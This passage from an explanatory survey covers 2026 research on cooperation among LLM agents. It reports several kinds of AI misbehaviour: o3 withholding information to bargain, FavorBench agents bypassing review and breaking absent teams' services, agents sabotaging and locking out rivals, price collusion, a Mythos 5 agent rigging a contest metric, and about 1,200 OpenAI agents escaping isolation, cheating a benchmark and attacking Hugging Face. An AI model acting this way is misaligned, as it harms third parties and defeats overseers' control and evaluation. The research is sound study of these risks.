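Rᵢ = 10,000 · (tasks submitted by agent i)

group revenue = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Sending a piece changes the recipient's revenue but not the sender's. A selfish agent would therefore have no direct reason either to send or to withhold, while an agent that followed its instructions would always send. Without sharing, almost nothing gets done. If an agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that it already holds the four it needs for a task is

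10/100 · 9/99 · 8/98 · 7/97 ≈ 0.00005

The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Requested pieces arrive in time for the next round, so an agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. At that rate, ten agents finish 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204, because pieces gradually spread through the group and some later tasks needed fewer requests.

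Yadav and colleagues used this figure as the ceiling. The last two columns of the table come from another test, in which a program took over part of the agents' work.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Share with requests automated | Share with replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
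| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a less capable model. Across all eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and general capability, as measured by people's ratings on the site Chatbot Arena, was 0.16. This near-zero correlation does not support the idea that more capable models cooperate less, but eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

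### Unwilling or unable

A group can do badly because its agents won't send information or because they don't ask for it properly. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one setup, a program asks for every missing piece of information, so the agents only have to reply and submit. In the other, a program sends every piece that an agent asks for, so the agents only have to ask and submit.

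Automating the replies raised o3 from 16.9 to 94.9 per cent of the ceiling, so its agents knew what to ask for and when to submit. Automating the requests made no real difference, which suggests that the agents were failing to send what others asked for. Gemini-2.5-Flash's agents, by contrast, shared when asked but often failed to request what they needed. They reached 86.4 per cent when the program made the requests and only 25.6 per cent when it sent the replies.

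The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its agents answered 94.6 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, which suggests they were willing to help, but when requests were automated, the group's performance fell to 17.2 per cent of the ceiling. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure of cooperation, though it could equally be overload. The agents exchanged nearly twice as many messages as in the ordinary game and submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks they were ready to submit, down from 95 per cent. Failing to submit their own finished tasks isn't withholding help, so automated requests measure willingness only if the agents can keep up with them.

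The agents' private notes help show which explanation fits which model. Each agent had to write down its thinking on every turn, and no other agent could see it. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage and putting oneself first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything.

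So o3 does seem to have withheld information on purpose, but the evidence that o3-mini did is weak. A keyword search can't show that the notes caused the behaviour, since a model may write a justification for something it would have done anyway. But judging by o3's notes, its agents went wrong by treating the exchange as a market, which the rules didn't require. Bargaining makes no sense for an agent whose goal is the revenue of the whole group, though it might for one that cared only about its own revenue and expected the others to bargain too.

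### A protocol, a bonus and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a protocol that told agents the best strategy, which was to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit immediately. The second was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the board that showed every agent's revenue, in case it encouraged rivalry. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

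| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to send. It nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3's agents had been withholding help, but o3 still reached only about half the ceiling. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, although the automated test had classed it as unwilling. Perhaps its agents had not taken the general instruction to cooperate to mean that they should send whatever anyone asked for.

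The effect of hiding the scores is harder to interpret because the same change also removed public notices and the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts. Any of these could explain why o3-mini improved. The apparent drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is within the margin of error.

Small bonuses work here because agents lose nothing by sharing. *CoopEval* (2026) compared remedies for social dilemmas, where agents do give something up by cooperating. Contracts and mediators were the most effective among capable models. Under a contract, players agree to payments that depend on the outcome. With a mediator, players can let it make their decisions for them. Repeated play also encouraged cooperation, but much less when the partners kept changing.

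### What newer models do

All eight models date from 2025. Tests of later models use different tasks, so they can't show directly whether o3's successors would still bargain, but they cover related skills.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, put 19 models into small teams and scored each only on tasks it could solve alone. In one group of tests, a teammate holds the deciding fact but doesn't realise that it matters, so the model has to keep asking. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tests, compared with 30 per cent for models with openly available weights. The leading models' result is encouraging about the kind of asking at which Gemini-2.5-Flash failed, but it is weaker evidence about whether models withhold help.

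Taking initiative was harder. The leading models passed 73 per cent of tests in which a colleague needed help but nobody asked the model to help. In one test, a supplier announced that prices would rise by 9 per cent on Monday, the day a colleague on leave had planned an approved order of £18,640. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders from the increase. In a test about scheduling surgery, Opus noticed a colleague's mistake that Astra missed.

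Unlike o3, these models rarely chose not to help. Wu and colleagues examined six models more closely and found that in 88 of 91 failures the model had never noticed the need. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of these models took the initiative in 92 per cent of tests on a quiet day and 72 per cent on a busy one. General capability predicted much of the overall teamwork score, unlike in the information game, but models of nearly equal capability could differ by up to 11 points.

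Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) studied a closer parallel to free sharing in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. Five copies of a model each had to work out the same eight hidden mathematical functions from a few measurements, without knowing that the others had the same functions. Each was scored only on its own answers, and the instructions mentioned a message board without asking anyone to use it. Groups of GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and Gemini 4 Argon 29. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 posted nothing.

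Only the three most talkative models gained much from the board. Argon's score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. Its agents organised their measurements early, and in one run an agent asked the others to hold theirs until the first results were in. Astra's agents tended to share results after using up most of their measurements. When agents of Claude Fable 5.1 had 16 or more measurements per function, they posted final summaries that no other agent opened, so those posts didn't help.

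Agents may leave useful results for a partner they have not been told about. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the instructions presented a shared store as a convenience for the agent itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 always saved its intermediate result there, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100 runs. The partner could use whatever it found in the store, so an agent's habit of saving its own work had the same effect as helping.

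### Favours outside the agreed process

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies help that workplace rules don't provide for. Its benchmark, FavorBench, places two agents in a shared software project. Each agent owns certain files and earns points only for its own tasks. One agent, the requester, always needs a change to a file that the other owns. The requester is supposed to send the proposed change to a reviewer, who approves it if it won't harm other teams. The owner needs nothing from the requester, so it can't expect a favour in return.

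The reviewer responds during the first two tasks but not the remaining ten. Choudhury and colleagues count it as a favour if the owner makes the change for the requester without review. An offer or a word of approval doesn't count.

Half of the ten tasks are traps, where the most obvious change breaks an absent team's service. For example, a requester needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the project's limit is 100. Raising the limit for everybody breaks another team's service, while adding a separate limit for the requester is safe. Every trap has a safe solution of this kind, but the tests the agents can run don't reveal the damage caused by the obvious change.

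The table gives results from runs in which the first two tasks contained no traps. The last column comes from a second benchmark based on real software projects. That benchmark had no absent teams, so it could not measure harm.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours the owner volunteered | Favours on trap tasks that did harm | Tasks with a favour, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 45.0% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
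| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 89.4% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 28.2% | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 89.0% |

A favour counts as volunteered if the requester wrote only to the reviewer, and the owner saw the message in a shared channel and acted on it. Owners rarely refused outright. When they did no favour, they usually either endorsed the change without making it or did nothing.

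Claude Sonnet 5.5 did many favours in the real projects but almost never caused harm in FavorBench, because it tended to choose changes that affected only the requester. The other models became more careful when the first two tasks were traps in which they could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. The share of harmful favours then fell to 25.0 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, 52.3 per cent for DeepSeek and 42.5 per cent for Gemini.

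The agents didn't avoid review for its own sake. In a group of runs with GPT-6 Luna where the reviewer remained available throughout, the agents did no favours, and requesters completed 93 per cent of their tasks, compared with 54 per cent when the reviewer stopped responding. The instructions told an agent how to get changes made to files it didn't own, but they didn't tell an owner to refuse a colleague who needed a change to the owner's file. In many human teams, agreeing to such a request would be normal. The damage to absent teams is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the number of favours.

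### Which rules changed the favours

Choudhury and colleagues tested several changes with GPT-6 Luna. Under the standard instructions in these tests, it did favours on 86 per cent of tasks. A rule that requesters must ask only the reviewer ended direct requests, but owners still volunteered favours on 61 per cent of tasks. Making messages private cut the rate to 20 per cent. Requiring agents to make only the changes their own task needed cut it to zero. Owners still completed their tasks, but the requesters were stuck.

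Owners also did fewer favours when they had less spare time. They normally had 15 turns per task. With eight turns, the rate of favours fell to 43 per cent, and with four it fell to zero. When the researchers told owners with four turns to help if they could, the rate rose to 87 per cent, so the owners had been able to help but had put their own work first.

Two other measures aimed to make favours safer without forbidding them. One deducted points from both agents if they broke an absent team's service. The other reported such damage after each task and identified the exact change that had caused it. Multiplying the rate of favours by the share that did harm gives the number of each kind per 100 trap tasks:

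| Measure | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 44 |
| Penalty | 17 | 54 |
| Report of the cause | 18 | 69 |

Both measures roughly halved the number of harmful favours, but agents did more harmless ones with the reports. But such feedback arrives only after the damage, so it protects the next team but not the one whose service has just failed.

### Help that someone wants and help that is permitted

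In both studies, the recipient agent wanted the help. In the information game, the instructions also authorised it, and no third party could lose. FavorBench had a procedure for checking the help, which might harm teams that were absent. A request is good evidence that the person asking wants something, but it isn't evidence of what others have agreed to or how the help would affect them. Making agents more eager to help would therefore improve results in the information game but could worsen them in FavorBench.

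A strict rule that an agent do only what its own task requires would also block acceptable help, such as GPT-6 Astra placing its absent colleague's order. That help was acceptable because somebody had already approved the order, so Astra changed only the date. In FavorBench, nobody with the authority to approve the change had seen it.

A strict rule gives up more when the helper is careful. Suppose a favour gives the requester 1 unit of benefit, breaking a service does the absent team L units of harm, and half the tasks are traps. If favours are equally common on both kinds of task, DeepSeek's harm rate of 70 per cent on traps gives each favour about a 0.5 · 0.70 = 0.35 chance of doing harm. A favour from DeepSeek is therefore worthwhile on average only if L is below 1/0.35, or about 2.9. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the margin of error allows a harm rate of up to 5 per cent on traps, so the chance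 of harm is at most 0.025 and a favour is worthwhile on average for any L below 40. The calculation leaves out the value of a reliable review process, which even a harmless favour may weaken.

Agents respect limits better when someone states them. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026), programming assistants received harmless tasks, with or without a separate statement of what they were allowed to touch. Anthropic's Claude Code went beyond its permission in 17.1 per cent of scenarios without the statement, and in none of the same scenarios with it. Qu suspects that the statement only gives an agent a text to match its actions against, without teaching it to judge where its permission ends. Because no such text can cover everything, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges agents by their "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user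 would understand themselves to have authorised. An agent has to infer this from incomplete evidence, much as the Minecraft assistant had to infer the design of a house.

Agents also respond to factors irrelevant to whether help is needed or allowed. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether models would comfort other agents or give up resources for them. Some of the patterns were sensible. Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed great distress, and less likely to step into a hostile conversation when doing so left more of its other work undone.

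But when Opus could give resources to a peer, it did so 51 per cent of the time when the peer was GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", and 15 per cent of the time when the peer was Opus labelled "GPT-5.5". Cassel and colleagues found that Opus seldom mentioned the label as a reason. It usually wrote that it gave resources to a peer labelled as Claude because this was efficient, and that it refused a peer with another label because it had to focus on its own task.

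## Groups of Claude agents building, sharing information and competing

In the information game and FavorBench, agents did small, well-defined favours for one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers less structured work, in which groups of Claude agents had hours to organise themselves around a large job. Anthropic tested several generations of its models, from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, through the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to the newest, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

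### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

In one experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, where they could make plans and review each other's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each finding was new and valid. Anthropic compared this setup with its usual method, in which agents search assigned parts of the code without communicating.

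With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within each project's core code. Roughly half of the group's findings came from outside that core.

| | Independent agents | Group of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
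| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | 3.2 | about 4.9 |

Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the last measure. That row counts the tokens the group spent searching outside the core, which makes the group look worse, but the group also had the advantage of picking whichever parts of the core seemed easiest.

The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even with its larger budget. The better evidence of coordination is that its agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinated group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

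Searching for flaws suits a group because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. On other tasks, extra agents often don't help. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent systems, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools and tests. Five of the six systems scored between 2.56 and 11.29 points below the single agent and cost more to run, while the sixth scored about the same as the single agent. According to *TeamBench* (2026), teams help on tasks where a single agent struggles but do worse on those where it already performs well.

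### A game built by up to 80 agents

Agents depend on each other much more when they write one program together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web, and gave them 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. In one version, Anthropic only told the agents to form teams. In another, it listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

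The choice of instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. They didn't run at a speed people could play, and nobody could easily make sense of the controls. But the models differed in how they worked together. Anthropic tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up merged into the common program, and how much the agents worked on the same files. If x is the share of a file that an agent wrote itself, its code-sharing score is

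Σ x(1 − x) / Σ x, summed over all files

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20 per cent of another scores (0 + 0.2 · 0.8) / 1.2 ≈ 0.13, while one that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while working on files that others had written, and even they shared fairly little code.

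Dividing a job into territories is a form of coordination, as it was at the river in Clean Up, and human programmers do it deliberately. Anthropic therefore seems a little harsh in describing agents that keep to their own files as hardly working together. The division becomes a weakness when the pieces have to fit together, as they do in a game. Since no group made a good game, the experiment can't show which way of working produces better results.

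### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents came online at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their own branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If one picks two of those agents at random, the chance that they chose the same name is at least

18/30 · 17/29 ≈ 0.35

even though they could have typed anything. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures although they could have talked to each other.

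Sameness is a particular problem when a job has different roles. Take the two drones from the first section, which score 1 if they cover different areas and 0 if they both fly to the same one. Suppose both run the same model with the same information, so each flies north with the same probability p. The chance that they split up is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

When two identical drones choose independently between flying north and south, the chance that they go different ways is at most 0.5, which they reach by each tossing a coin. If both are 90 per cent likely to fly north, the chance falls to 0.18, and if both are certain to, it is zero. Better reasoning doesn't help, because any argument that leads one drone to fly north leads the other to do the same. When n agents each choose at random among n roles, with every role equally likely, the chance of filling every role is n!/nⁿ, or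 0.22 for three agents and 0.04 for five.

Any difference that both drones know about solves the problem. If one has an odd number and the other an even number, and only odd numbers fly north, they succeed every time. A message such as "I'll take north" also works, provided one drone sends it before the other sends the same message. The drones' tendency to choose alike would help in a game like the one with ten levers, where two players score by making the same choice.

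When agents all make the same decision, a small mistake can also become a large one. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all tried to get in first by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the players could talk, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

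In a pricing game, the agents' similarity helped them and would have harmed their customers. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and were told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Both are collusion, but the second kind is harder to prevent because there are no messages to ban.

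Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It also suggests a central forum where agents can agree on procedures, but thinks the benefit will depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

### Whom to believe

An agent in a group has to decide how much to trust the others. Anthropic first tested this with a listening agent and four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on the scouts' reports. Nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. The reports partly overlapped, though, so a false one would sooner or later contradict an honest one and the listener could find out.

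Newer models were harder to mislead. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

The other test required agents to believe information that only one of them had. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows one point in favour of Ben that the others don't. Each agent sees Ann ahead by three to one, but their combined facts favour Ben by four to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

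Anthropic tested each model on 400 decisions about hiring, investments and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected from chance because the facts known to every agent pointed to the wrong answer.

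People in groups often don't mention a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once the others agree with each other, and Anthropic sees a similar pattern in its agents. This needn't be deliberate, unlike the way o3's agents withheld information when sharing it had no downside for them.

An agent that became more suspicious of everyone might catch the liar in one test but would also dismiss the colleague with the deciding fact in the other. Anthropic concludes that trust has to be conditional, and that people manage this with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which agents don't yet have. But a fairly simple rule would do well in both tests: believe a report unless at least two other sources contradict it. An agent following this rule would reject the liar's reports, which contradict those of the other scouts, and accept the point in favour of Ben, which nobody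 contradicts. The rule fails when a liar makes a claim that nobody else can check, so the agent would then need to know the source's reputation.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

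Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Anthropic counted a run as settled by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, with dozens of unresolved conflicts for each model. Some runs ended because the agents passively refused to escalate further. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs.

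That last figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then undid the lockout and made peace. Anthropic points out that a more capable model can also take forceful action more quickly.

The truces also differed. In many, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a person to step in, which a sensible employee would have done at the start. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions, although none of the users had agreed to settle the conflict this way.

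### One agent for everyone or one agent each

People's instructions seldom contradict each other so completely. More often, each person's agent tries to get a larger share of something limited. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two ways of handling this: a single agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

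| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, which involved group food orders and travel bookings, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

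The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents never did anything. As the team grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. GPT and Qwen agents were less passive, but they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide behaviour that the affected users would object to.

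With food orders and bookings, messages tended to arrive too late. Across four models, someone told the purchasing agent about the special request in at least 94 per cent of runs, but the agent had the message in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when they reran the orders without the block.

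More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message each other did better than those whose agents could (81.0 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent in the same scenarios). Agents without messaging could still read what the others had recorded in shared patient notes.

In the computing-budget experiment, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own. Every version they tried beat the leaderless team, including one in which the leader could only give advice. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. By contrast, the chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment made little difference. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the successful leader had a clear problem and a clear rule to apply, which the goal of making a good game doesn't provide.

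### Two tests of long collaboration

Claude models also took part in *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. Teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills have to mine, craft, trade and fight together. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52 per cent of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45 per cent, GPT-5 Mini 36 per cent and DeepSeek R1-70B 20 per cent. All four are small or older models. Shu and colleagues have since added Muse-Glimmer-30B, which completed 38 per cent, and a small Gemma 4 model, which completed about 35 per cent in provisional results.

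Many failures came from agents losing track of one another. Of the communication errors in Gemini's runs, 37.7 per cent were out-of-date or redundant messages, such as asking whether the sticks for a staff were ready when the staff was already finished. In another 16.4 per cent, an agent confused roles by misstating its own job or asking the wrong teammate for materials.

Shu and colleagues report that less than a third of the best model's actions contributed to success. This overstates the teams' waste, because every action in a failed task counts as useless. In the tasks Gemini completed, about 61 per cent of its actions contributed. Without communication, Gemini's success rate fell from 52.0 to 22.9 per cent, below the 28.6 per cent of a single agent that held all the roles.

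Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, separated coordination from general skill. In their survival game, ALEM, three agents earn some rewards for ordinary progress and others for acting together. Two agents may have to strike the same rock at the same moment, for example, or one may start mining and another finish within a few steps. These are the scores on the hard setting, as percentages of the highest possible reward:

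| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Best RL agents, after a billion steps of training | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Gemini coordinated about as well as agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps, though it had never practised it. It did better than them at joint construction, which takes a long chain of preparation. Averaged over all difficulties, Gemini earned 7 per cent of the available reward for joint construction, while the trained agents earned nothing, presumably because trial and error rarely produces the whole chain. All the scores are low, but the three people reached theirs after only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps. Tessera and colleagues tested no Claude models, and Google and OpenAI have since released successors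 to the two leading models, so current models may do better.

Communication again mattered most. Without it, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6.

Tessera and colleagues also tried six teams made up of different models. All six coordinated worse than their members did on average in single-model teams, by 3.3 points overall, although ordinary progress was slightly higher in most of them. Different models may find it easier to take different roles, but they also share fewer habits, which matters when two agents have to act at the same moment.

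### Does coordination come with intelligence?

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually, but its own results are more encouraging. The newer models merged more of their work, were harder to mislead, pooled their facts better and made peace more often. On hidden profiles, Mythos 5 reached about 85 per cent, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Gains in so many different tests suggest that general progress played some part.

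However, greater intelligence may not have caused the gains, because successive models also differ in how Anthropic trained them. The gains were also uneven. Sonnet 5 was the best at working on shared files, but the Sonnet models were the easiest for the lying scout to mislead. In ALEM, GPT-5.4 made twice as much ordinary progress as the small Gemma model but earned less than half as much for coordination. *Worse Together* provides better evidence for Anthropic's view because each comparison used the same model, so Opus 5 was equally intelligent whether it served one user or all of them.

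*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check for safety problems affecting the whole system, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they came across. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend with model capability. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

So Anthropic is right that a more capable or better aligned model doesn't guarantee a well-coordinated group, but capability does seem to help. Anthropic also says that its models know in the abstract that sources have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but don't act on this knowledge unless someone prompts them. The clinic experiment suggests that something similar holds for coordination in general. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information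 from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams' scores then rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the single agent's 84.3, with no change to the model. In the game experiment, by contrast, neither assigning roles nor appointing a chief executive made much difference. Instructions are less useful when nobody can specify what the agents are doing wrong.

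## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that cooperated without permission

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group that nobody had planned, unlike the groups that Anthropic's researchers set up. OpenAI was testing the agents on a security benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. The isolation failed, and the agents began communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

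*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Agents with seemingly impossible tasks came across each other while looking for ways to cheat.

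The agents soon learned to work out the hidden text without using the flaw, but they believed the scoring would check how they had obtained it. Most of their joint work aimed to get around that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scoring there. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the text they already had.

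Each agent had its own task and its own score, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The incident is therefore evidence that they were inclined to cooperate, as well as able to.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. By tracing 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, they estimated that the transcripts cover just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

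That was far more than three people could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading and counting. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and an internal research model had run the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. Its findings about motives therefore deserve less trust than the messages themselves. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

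### Questions, answers and shared results

The first message on the board, on 8 July, asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the totals were:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
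| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The investigators sorted the messages by simple text patterns, so the numbers are approximate. In one typical exchange, an agent asked another for a technique the other seemed to have. The second replied that it had no such technique, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the details.

Agents also passed on their work before their time ran out. About ten hours after the board began, its founder heard from a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, which meant it could keep working for much longer. The founder sent its notes so that the new agent could take over the research.

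Most sharing brought the helper no clear benefit, and agents often noted in their reasoning that a step would help their "peers" but not themselves. In the information game, o3's agents held information back to bargain with it, but Wijk and colleagues found very few explicit trades on the board. They also noticed no free-riding, although agents did prefer joint work that might help with their own task. But agents gave up little by sharing, because an agent with an impossible task had little else to do.

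Agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents shared a lot of context, as copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95 per cent of the agents ran the same model, which is close to self-play in the Hanabi experiments. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate as smoothly with unfamiliar partners.

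### A coordinator nobody appointed

The newcomer that received the founder's notes became the board's main coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

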